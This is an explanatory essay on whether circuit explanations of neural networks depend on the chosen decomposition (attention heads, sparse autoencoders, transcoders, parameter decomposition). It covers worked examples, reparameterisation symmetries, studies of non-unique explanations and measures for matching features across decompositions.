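# Do circuit explanations of a neural network depend on how the network is divided into parts?

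## What is a circuit explanation, and what are its parts?

A circuit explanation is an account of how a trained neural network produces one particular behaviour. It consists of a few of the network's internal parts, a description of what each part does, and the claim that together they produce the behaviour. Such explanations come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms neural networks run. Researchers have offered them for how a language model chooses between "is" and "are", completes an acronym, or picks the right pronoun. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) splits the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what the parts do, then test the descriptions. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a part before they can say what the parts do, and there is more than one reasonable way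 to decide.

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) compute something from it and add the result back in. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head working at the last word can "attend" to earlier words, which means it gives them weights and copies information from them in proportion. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the vector's original size. The numbers between the two matrices are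 the neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The numbers computed on a particular text are the model's activations, and the matrices, which are fixed after training, are its weights.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

The field's standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, performs this task. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. A simple procedure would solve the task: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice,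 and output the other. The researchers wanted to know whether anything in the network corresponds to that procedure.

Wang and colleagues took attention heads as their components and left the MLPs running as normal. One can then picture the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subset of this graph that is supposed to be responsible for the behaviour. To find it, they worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output along a chosen route with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John" shrank, the head mattered along that route.

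The search gave 26 heads in seven classes, and three of the classes carry the main line of the explanation:

- Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and write out a signal that marks where the repeated name stood.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) are active at the end of the sentence. They pass that signal on to the name movers, which then put less attention on "John".
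- Name mover heads, also active at the end, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

Each entry in this list gives a component's role, which is what makes the component active and what it changes downstream. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that a description cover both. The evidence for the name movers' role is fairly strong. The more a name mover attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (the correlation is above 0.81). When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Their evidence for the duplicate token heads' role is mostly attention patterns, and they write that they skipped some further checks for lack of time.

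The test of the whole circuit is ablation: switch off everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. "Off" needs a definition. Setting a head's output to zero is the obvious one, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may depend on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way. They preferred to replace the output by its average over sentences with three different names, which keeps the grammar and removes the information about who appears twice. With everything outside the circuit ablated like this, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is the circuit's faithfulness. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a version with a floor:

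faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure of the behaviour, C the circuit, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it only matches the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The score depends on the measure and the kind of ablation, so a faithfulness of 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing both.

An explanation can also score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. If a model runs two identical circuits side by side and either one is enough, an explanation that names only one is perfectly faithful but misses half of the mechanism. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, compensated. They therefore added a completeness check,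 which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and tests whether the two still behave alike. Their circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but badly on sets they had deliberately searched for, where the discrepancy reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The explanation is still among the most detailed to date, and the task remains in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it as its test case, also on GPT-2 small.

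### Four ways of choosing the parts

**Architectural units.** Heads and neurons are already part of the network, so finding them requires no training, and together they make up the model exactly. But neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron is active in several unrelated contexts. Sharkey and colleagues report that heads are too, and that some representations seem to extend over several heads or layers. Any description of a polysemantic unit must either list several roles or apply only to the task under study. Researchers still study circuits made of neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

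**Sparse autoencoders.** One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space that it shares with no single neuron. This can work if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find those directions. It divides the activations at one place in the network. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, train a small network to rewrite each activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary:

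x ≈ x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … , with loss ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term of the loss penalises errors in reconstructing x. The second penalises large coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two. The component is a feature, which consists of a direction fᵢ and a coefficient cᵢ that measures how active the feature is on a given token. One of their features is active almost only on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowers the score of a following "s", as in "let's". This feature has a role in the same sense as before, although it is a different kind of component.

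An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, the leftover error made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, and they included it in the circuit as error nodes. They traced how Pythia-70M, a small open model, chooses the correct verb form after "The athlete that the managers like". Some features in the circuit respond to whether the main subject is singular or plural, others mark the end of the relative clause and carry the number information there, and others promote singular or plural verbs. This explanation is easy to follow, but they kept the circuit to 86 nodes so that they could label it by hand, and its faithfulness was 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so a good part of the computation went through nodes with no identified role.

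**Transcoders.** An SAE feature before an MLP and one after it are both readable, but between them lie thousands of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore replace the MLP itself. A transcoder receives the MLP's input and learns to predict its output, again with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. What it divides is thus a step of computation, where an SAE divides the state at one point. Its component is a feature with two vectors: an encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion. This makes direct connections between features in different layers easy to calculate. The contribution of an earlier feature to a later one at the same token is

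(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

and only the first factor depends on the text.

A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so one feature can replace a chain of similar ones. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with these features, the most likely next token matched the original model's on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the errors back in and hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the outputs match exactly. They note that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms, so they also perturbed individual features in the original model and found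 that the effects mostly agreed with the circuit graph. Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the circuits show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

**Parameter decomposition.** The newest approach divides the weights. Suppose a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in a mechanism scattered over many neurons in several layers. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that a single vector in the space of all the weights implements this mechanism, and that deleting the vector would have no effect on text where the fact plays no part. They look for pieces that sum to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with only a few needed on any one input. They call the first requirement faithfulness too, but warn that it differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. Pieces that sum to the original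 weights must reproduce the model's behaviour when all of them are present, but quite different weights could also reproduce it.

Storing every piece as a full set of weights takes a lot of memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, which each respond to one input direction and write to one output direction. There may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A small learned function estimates how necessary each piece is on each input, and the pieces are trained so that the model's output stays the same when the unnecessary ones are scaled down by random amounts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a search for the ablations that do the most damage. The output should stay the same when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed, not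 only when all of them are removed at once. For example, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both would change nothing, but removing either alone could change the output a lot, so both have to count as necessary.

They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, and on average 205 were necessary at any one token. The sum is exact only because it includes a remainder term, which training keeps small. The robustness to ablation is also only partial. The output stayed fairly close to the original's when the search for damaging ablations ran for 20 steps, but diverged widely at 160. They argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. On "The princess lost her crown", a circuit of 150 pieces accounts for much of the prediction of "her". Its strongest route carries the information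 that "princess" is female to the word "lost" through attention in the last layer. Most of the pieces in the attention matrices span several heads, so they have no counterpart among the components that Wang and colleagues used.

### The question

A circuit explanation involves three choices. The first is the decomposition, which determines what components exist. The second is the circuit, a selection of those components that depends on the search method, the ablation and the level of faithfulness the researcher accepts. The third is the role, an interpretation of what each selected component does, which can change while the component stays the same. For example, earlier work named induction heads for continuing repeated patterns: after "A B … A", they raise the score of "B". In the GPT-2 small circuit, where they are one of the smaller classes, they supply a signal about where "John" first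 appeared in the sentence about Mary and John.

An explanation in terms of heads and another in terms of features may disagree only because the two researchers searched differently or described similar components in different words. To isolate the effect of the decomposition, we have to keep the network, the behaviour and the tests the same, and know how much circuits and roles vary when the decomposition does not change. If two decompositions of the same network each yield a circuit for the same behaviour, and both circuits pass the same tests, the question is whether the two explanations describe the same computation.

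## Why can one network be divided in more than one way?

Even a network whose hidden state is just two numbers can have two explanations of the same behaviour. For example, a network could take as input a pair x = (x₁, x₂), where each number is either 1 or −1. Its hidden state h is a copy of the input, and its output is y = h₁, so it returns the first number on each of the four possible inputs.

To write the hidden state down, one has to choose a basis, which is a set of directions along which to measure the vector. Basis A consists of the two coordinates themselves, h₁ and h₂. Basis B uses the same axes turned by 45 degrees:

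u = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,  v = (h₁ − h₂)/√2,  so that y = (u + v)/√2

Nothing gets lost on the way from A to B, because u and v together determine h₁ and h₂. A change of basis changes the components and leaves the vector as it was. The table shows B's components on the four inputs, and the output after ablating each component in turn by setting it to zero. (Every component averages zero over the four inputs, so ablating with the average gives the same numbers.)

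| Input | u | v | Output | Without h₁ | Without h₂ | Without u | Without v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | √2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −√2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | √2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −√2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

In basis A, the explanation is simply that h₁ carries the first number to the output. Ablating h₁ destroys the output on every input, while ablating h₂ changes nothing, even though h₂ is always active. In basis B, only u is active when the two numbers are equal, and it carries their common sign to the output. When they differ, only v is active, and it carries the sign of the first number. Ablating u destroys the output only on the two inputs where the numbers are equal, and ablating v destroys it only on the other two. Both descriptions are exact, and the ablations confirm every role they assign.

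Still, someone who knew only explanation B could easily conclude that the network checks whether its inputs agree and then takes one of two routes, while explanation A has no such step.

Which basis is better depends on whether a researcher wants few active components on each input or the smallest circuit for the behaviour. On every input, B has one active component and A has two. B also has a lower value of the usual SAE penalty, because its absolute coefficients sum to about 1.41, compared with 2 for A. Over the whole dataset, however, reproducing the behaviour takes only one component in A but both in B. If m in the faithfulness formula given earlier is the average of the output times the correct answer, the circuit {h₁} scores 1 and the circuit {u} scores 0.5. In basis B, only the full set {u, v} reaches 1.

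The comparison also depends on the data. If the inputs could be any pair of numbers, such as (3, 1), u and v would usually both be active and B would lose its advantage. If the dataset contained only pairs of equal numbers, u alone would be enough, and each basis would need one component.

This network has no nonlinearity and no attention. Some parts of a real transformer, which has both, can be divided just as freely, but other parts allow less choice.

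### The residual stream and the neurons

Every head and MLP reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Now rotate the whole stream, replacing h by Qh. To do this, multiply every writing matrix by Q on the left and every reading matrix W by Qᵀ on the right. A reader then computes

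(W Qᵀ)(Q h) = W h

which is what it computed before. Between the stream and each reader there is also a normalisation step. In many models this is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. Rotation does not affect length, so it makes no difference whether one rotates before or after. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper about compressing language models, uses this argument to prove that the rotated network gives the same output on every input. LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and this gives special status to one direction, the one in which all coordinates are equal. The proof covers such models only after a conversion that moves the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices. Learned scales for individual coordinates have to move in the same way, because, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes,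 scaling coordinates by different amounts does not commute with rotating them.

The result also holds in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained model with 200 million parameters and a version of RMSNorm. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotations, and they changed it by much less than the difference between two training runs with different seeds.

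Some individual coordinates of the stream stand out in trained models, although one would expect them to have no particular meaning. In a typical layer of an ordinary 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values. They also measured the activations' kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy-tailed they are, which should be 3 if the coordinates are arbitrary. It was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. They ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as causes and came to suspect the training algorithm, Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but they could not prove it. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports the suspicion by comparing ordinary training with training in a rotated parameter space, where the rotation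 is undone afterward. The two procedures give the same model with plain gradient descent but different models with Adam.

This probably doesn't make the coordinates good components, because the alignment looks like a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with fixed random rotations at every point where a layer reads or writes. These models performed as well as the ordinary one, and the heavy tails disappeared from their residual streams.

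Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero. Applying it to the vector (1, −1) in basis A gives (1, 0). In basis B the same vector is u = 0, v = √2, which has no negative entries, so ReLU leaves it unchanged, and converting back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on the basis in which ReLU is applied. According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only linear changes of basis that give the same result whether made before or after ReLU are reordering the neurons and multiplying each by a positive number. In this sense, ReLU distinguishes the neuron axes from other possible axes, while nothing in the network does this for the axes of the residual stream.

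This is a good argument for taking neurons as components, but it is not conclusive, because it only limits how one can rewrite the weights around the nonlinearity. After the nonlinearity, the neurons' values form a vector, and the next matrix can read any direction in it. The next layer may therefore respond to a feature spread across, for example, forty neurons.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head decides how much weight one token gives to another by means of a score. It computes a query q = W_Q x from the vector x of the token that is looking, and a key k = W_K x′ from the vector x′ of the token it looks at. The score is the product qᵀk. Take any invertible matrix G, replace W_Q by G W_Q, and replace W_K by G⁻ᵀ W_K, where G⁻ᵀ is the inverse of G's transpose. The new score is

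(G q)ᵀ (G⁻ᵀ k) = qᵀ Gᵀ G⁻ᵀ k = qᵀ k

Every score stays the same, and so does everything the head does afterwards. G can be chosen more freely here than in the residual stream, because it may stretch and shear as well as rotate. Suppose the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1) because G doubles the first coordinate. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, so they now look fairly similar, but no score changes because the first coordinate of every key is halved. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude more generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a quantity changes when one rewrites the weights without changing the function, it is a property of the way the weights are written.

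Rewriting a head in this way leaves its scores, attention patterns and output exactly as they were. If an explanation assigns a role to the third coordinate of a query, and that role disappears when the head is rewritten, it is unclear what fact about the network the role described. This is unclear even if a circuit explanation is only about one trained network, with the weights it has, and not about all the networks that compute the same function.

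Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, take away much of this freedom. They divide the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score becomes qᵀRk, where R depends on the distance between the two tokens, and it stays the same only if

Gᵀ R G⁻ᵀ = R for every distance

G must therefore commute with all the rotations. Each pair turns at its own rate, so G cannot mix different pairs, and within a pair it can only rotate and scale. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that nothing else is possible for almost all weights. In a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of values one can choose freely from 4,096 to 64. Yao and colleagues point out that the angles between queries are still arbitrary, because different pairs can scale by different amounts.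 GPT-2 instead adds its position information to the input, so its heads keep the full freedom. The value and output matrices, which a head uses to copy information, have a similar freedom in both kinds of model because no rotation comes between them.

Tran and colleagues show that, for almost all weights, two attention layers that compute the same function must have the same heads, though the heads' order and internal coordinates may differ. So rewriting a layer without changing its function could not have merged or split the name movers of the GPT-2 small circuit. A mechanism can still use several heads at once, as in the parameter decomposition described earlier.

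### Splitting a weight matrix

Parameter decomposition divides weight matrices into rank-one pieces, and here the freedom is very large. Such a piece has the form a bᵀ, where b is its input direction and a its output direction. If we collect the vectors a as the columns of a matrix P and the vectors b as the columns of a matrix N, then for any invertible matrix L

W = a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + … = P Nᵀ = (P L)(N L⁻ᵀ)ᵀ

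Each choice of L gives another list of pieces with the same sum. The opening example is a case of this. Its hidden state is a copy of the input, so its weight matrix is the identity, and

[1 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = ½[1 1; 1 1] + ½[1 −1; −1 1]

(the semicolon separates the rows). The first pair of pieces corresponds to basis A and the second to basis B. The survey *Tensor Decomposition for Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2016) states that a matrix has a unique decomposition of this kind only if its rank is one or we add further constraints.

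A standard constraint requires the input directions to be at right angles to each other, and likewise the output directions. This gives the singular value decomposition (SVD), which is unique apart from signs as long as the pieces all have different strengths. For the identity matrix the pieces have the same strength, so even the SVD does not distinguish between A and B. The SVD also has two drawbacks for finding mechanisms. It does not depend on what the rest of the network does with the output, and it never gives more pieces than the rank of the matrix, although a network in superposition may run more mechanisms than that. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method to an SVD without these limits, in which the pieces are parts of the matrix with similar effects later in the network.

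Requiring the pieces to sum to the original weights therefore does almost nothing to narrow the choice of decomposition. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate, but they reject it because it is needlessly long and its parts are polysemantic. They also require that the pieces be simple and that few be needed for each input. These requirements come from the minimum description length principle, under which the shortest description of some data is the best. There is some evidence that they work, because the method recovered, with a small error, the mechanisms of three toy networks that Braun and colleagues already understood. But the requirements do not always single out one decomposition. In the opening example, A and B meet them equally well, because every piece has rank one and each decomposition needs exactly one piece on any given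 input.

### More features than dimensions

The dictionary of an SAE usually has many more features than the activation vector has dimensions, and this adds a freedom that a basis does not have. In a basis, each vector has exactly one set of coefficients. Now take three features f₁, f₂ and f₃ in a plane, all of length one and 120 degrees apart. They sum to zero, so one can add the same number t to all three coefficients without any effect:

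x = 2f₁ + f₂ = (2 + t)f₁ + (1 + t)f₂ + t f₃

Setting t to 0, −1 or −2 gives the coefficients (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, −1) or (0, −1, −2). All three reconstruct x exactly, each with a different pair of active features, so counting active features does not distinguish them. Minimising the sum of absolute values would select the second, whose sum is 2 rather than 3. If the coefficients cannot be negative, as in an SAE whose encoder ends in a ReLU, only the first of the three is allowed. With n features in d dimensions, there are at least n − d independent ways to shift the coefficients without changing the reconstruction. A trained encoder returns one set of coefficients for each activation, so its users do not normally see the alternatives.

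One can also change the dictionary itself without changing the reconstruction, by mixing the features with an invertible matrix and applying the inverse to the coefficients. A sparsity penalty removes most of this freedom. Yao and colleagues observe that the only mixings that leave the penalty unchanged for all coefficients are those that reorder features or flip their signs. This is why basis A and basis B had different penalties. They add that sparsity reduces the ambiguity but does not always eliminate it. When sparsity does select one dictionary, the choice depends on the data and the exact form of the penalty.

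### Several explanations with the parts held fixed

Even after the parts are fixed, a network can have more than one explanation, as in the earlier case of two identical circuits, either of which is enough. Asking for the smallest circuit does not help there, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows with a network in which two nodes each copy the input, so the two single-node circuits tie for smallest. Intervening on one node at a time does help. If the left node is switched off, the full network still gives the right output, but the circuit with only the left node does not, which rules that circuit out. The same test on the right node rules out the other single-node circuit, so only the circuit with both nodes remains.

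In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how often more than one explanation passes the usual tests. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example is an MLP with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. They define an explanation as an algorithm built from logic gates, together with a mapping from the gates to the neurons that hold their values.

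They searched in two directions, the first of which starts from circuits. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and kept those that computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates. A neuron can count as an AND gate, for example, if some threshold separates its activation when both of its inputs are 1 from its activation in all other cases. Several gates often fit the same neuron.

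The second direction starts from algorithms. One algorithm for XOR computes it as "at least one, and not both". To test whether the network uses this algorithm, the researchers ran the network on one input and overwrote the neurons that supposedly hold a gate's value with their activations from another input. They then compared the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. A mapping from gates to neurons passes perfectly if the two outputs agree for every pair of inputs.

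In both directions, neither the algorithm nor its place in the network turned out to be unique:

| What is not unique | Given | Result in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | the behaviour | 85 circuits without error |
| The interpretation | one circuit | 535.8 consistent readings on average |
| The algorithm | the behaviour | both of the two algorithms tested passed |
| The subspace (here, the set of neurons) | one algorithm | 159 perfect mappings for the two algorithms together |

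The totals, which include more than 45,000 explanations from the first direction alone, probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all the mappings they found in another XOR network, where 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed. Two of the four, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically the same and use the same neurons. They differ only in whether a neuron is labeled by a condition or by its negation, and few people would call them rival explanations. The count of circuits may also include some that merely contain a smaller one, since the only condition was perfect accuracy. Other differences are more serious. In the network with 56 candidate formulas, either of two neurons could hold the value of "at least one", so the formula does not have a definite location. Two incompatible explanations are enough to show that the tests do not guarantee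 a unique one.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. They excluded networks in which they found no valid explanation. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

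They also tried several changes that might have removed the ambiguity. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates made no further significant difference. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400, so the total rose. They also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate.

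### What small networks can and cannot show

Researchers find circuits in a language model by searching, so if they report only one, they may just have stopped looking. In a toy network they can check every candidate. Doing so shows that an explanation can pass a perfect version of the usual tests and still have competitors.

We can't infer from an XOR network with six hidden neurons how common this is in large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, so there are very few cases on which an explanation could fail. A behaviour like choosing the right name in GPT-2 small covers many sentences, and each is a further test. But a large model also contains vastly more candidate circuits, and which of these effects is stronger is an empirical question.

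Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network, an MLP with two layers of 128 neurons followed by a few layers of three, which they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. In the last layers they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the first part of the network has any valid circuit, each of the 3,209 can complete it, so the whole network has at least that many. The argument is sound, but the part they enumerated was as small as the toy networks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar small networks, also found more equivalent circuits in wider layers. It found only a weak connection between uniqueness and methods that make a network sparser. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

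In these experiments, Méloux and colleagues always used neurons as the components, and their "subspaces" were sets of neurons. They did not compare one basis with another, so the ambiguity they found is in addition to the freedom to choose the parts.

They do not insist that an explanation be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control what a network does, they argue, several incompatible explanations may serve equally well, and it helps to state that purpose openly. If uniqueness is essential, for instance because an explanation should provide understanding, they consider the current tests insufficient. Choosing the sparsest circuit would not be enough, since it seems wrong to dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one more node. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for whatever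 it leaves out, or to combine several kinds of test. They also accept that uniqueness may be unattainable, and compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

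## How can the parts and circuits of two decompositions be matched?

To check whether two explanations agree, we first have to decide which components of one decomposition correspond to which components of the other. If both decompositions are SAEs trained on the same activations, this mostly means comparing directions. Matching heads to features is harder, because a head is not a single direction. Researchers have measures for comparing single components, sets of components and whole circuits, but two measures can give opposite results for the same pair of decompositions.

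### Single components

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. For SAE features, researchers normally compare the dictionary directions, also called decoder vectors.

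Unrelated vectors rarely have a cosine similarity of exactly 0. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, note that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an absolute cosine of about 0.035 on average. But matching selects the best of many candidates, which raises the cosine expected by chance. The nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given vector would have a cosine of almost 0.2 with it.

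The main fault of cosine similarity is that it compares one vector per component, and most components have more than one. For example, two SAE features can write the same direction but on different tokens, because their encoder vectors differ. If we treat a rank-one piece from a parameter decomposition as one long vector, the cosine between two pieces is the cosine between their input directions times the cosine between their output directions. If both of those are 0.8, the pieces score only 0.64.

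Given the similarities, there are two common ways to pair components. Suppose decomposition A has features a₁ and a₂, B has b₁ and b₂, and their cosines are:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| a₂ | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of A with the most similar feature of B, so one feature can be counted as the match of many. Here both a₁ and a₂ are matched to b₁, and b₂ is left over. One-to-one matching uses every feature once and maximises the total similarity. It is also called Hungarian matching, after the algorithm that finds the best pairing without trying them all. Here it pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65, compared with 1.20 for the other pairing. This method can separate a feature from its nearest neighbour, and it assigns partners even where nothing is similar.

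The choice between the two rules may not matter much in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and compared their features, counting a feature as matched if the cosine was high enough. Of the features matched by either rule, 97.8% were matched by both.

Averaging the nearest-neighbour similarities gives the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

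MMCS(A→B) = average over i of [ max over j of cos(aᵢ, bⱼ) ]

In the example, MMCS is (0.90 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875 from A to B and (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85 from B to A. The gap can be much larger if the dictionaries differ in size. If B contains all of A's features and an equal number at right angles to them, MMCS is 1 from A to B and 0.5 from B to A. Jedryszek and Crook average the two directions. The measure's main fault is that averaging over features can hide large differences in how well they match. If half the features have an exact twin and the other half have a best match of 0.4, MMCS is 0.7, the same as if every feature had a best match of 0.7.

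### The 0.7 threshold

Many researchers therefore also report how many features have a match above some threshold, usually 0.7. This threshold is generous, since two directions can be slightly more than 45 degrees apart and still match. In the two-number network from earlier, basis B is basis A turned by exactly 45 degrees, so the cosine between h₁ and u is 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, every component of A has a match in B, although the two bases led to different explanations. At a threshold of 0.71, no component of A has a match.

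When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold, fewer features counted as reappearing in nearly every training run and more counted as reappearing in almost none. This happened for every type of SAE they tried, but the types ranked in the same order. So a comparison between methods at one threshold is probably more reliable than a statement like "half of the features are reproducible".

Judgments about individual features can be even less reliable. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) used synthetic data whose true features are known. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary feature was high enough. Across three seeds, 55% of the features changed between "recovered" and "not recovered", while the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest dictionary feature changed by at most 0.0054.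 The preprint covers no real language models, and AI agents drafted most of it, including the experiment code. One remedy they consider is to replace the hard threshold with a linear ramp. With a ramp from 0.6 to 0.8, cosines of 0.69 and 0.71 would count as 0.45 and 0.55 of a match instead of 0 and 1.

A stricter matching criterion can reverse a conclusion. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, with and without a penalty on large weights, and compared three seeds. They count a feature as shared only if one-to-one matching gives it the same partner using encoder vectors as using decoder vectors, and both cosine similarities are above 0.7.

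| | MMCS | Decoder match above 0.7 | Shared, among features still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.48 | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 0.39 | 42.9% | 22.5% |

The penalty made the features slightly less reproducible by the first two measures and much more reproducible by the third. The measures may disagree partly because the penalty leaves many features unused, which can lower the first two figures. But the shared fraction is still 12.5% if we count the unused features. The strict criterion seems more relevant to a circuit explanation, because a feature's role depends on both vectors.

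### Sets of components

Two decompositions can represent the same information without having any component in common. To detect this, take the subspace that a set of A's features spans, meaning all the vectors one can build from them. Then project B's features onto it and measure how much of their squared length remains:

overlap = (‖Pb₁‖² + ‖Pb₂‖² + …) / (‖b₁‖² + ‖b₂‖² + …)

where P is the projection. Suppose A's features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and B's are the same pair turned by 45 degrees within their plane. No cosine exceeds 0.71, but the overlap is 1. If we replace one of B's features by (0.6, 0, 0.8), the projection keeps only 0.36 of its squared length and the overlap falls to 0.68.

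Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic case to show how training can produce this pattern. They took 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane, and summed eight features to make each activation vector. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspaces the SAEs learned for them were more similar across seeds than expected by chance, as one would expect if each SAE had learned a different basis for the same plane. They also found that GPT-2 features that hardly ever reappear individually lie in subspaces that do reappear. They present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

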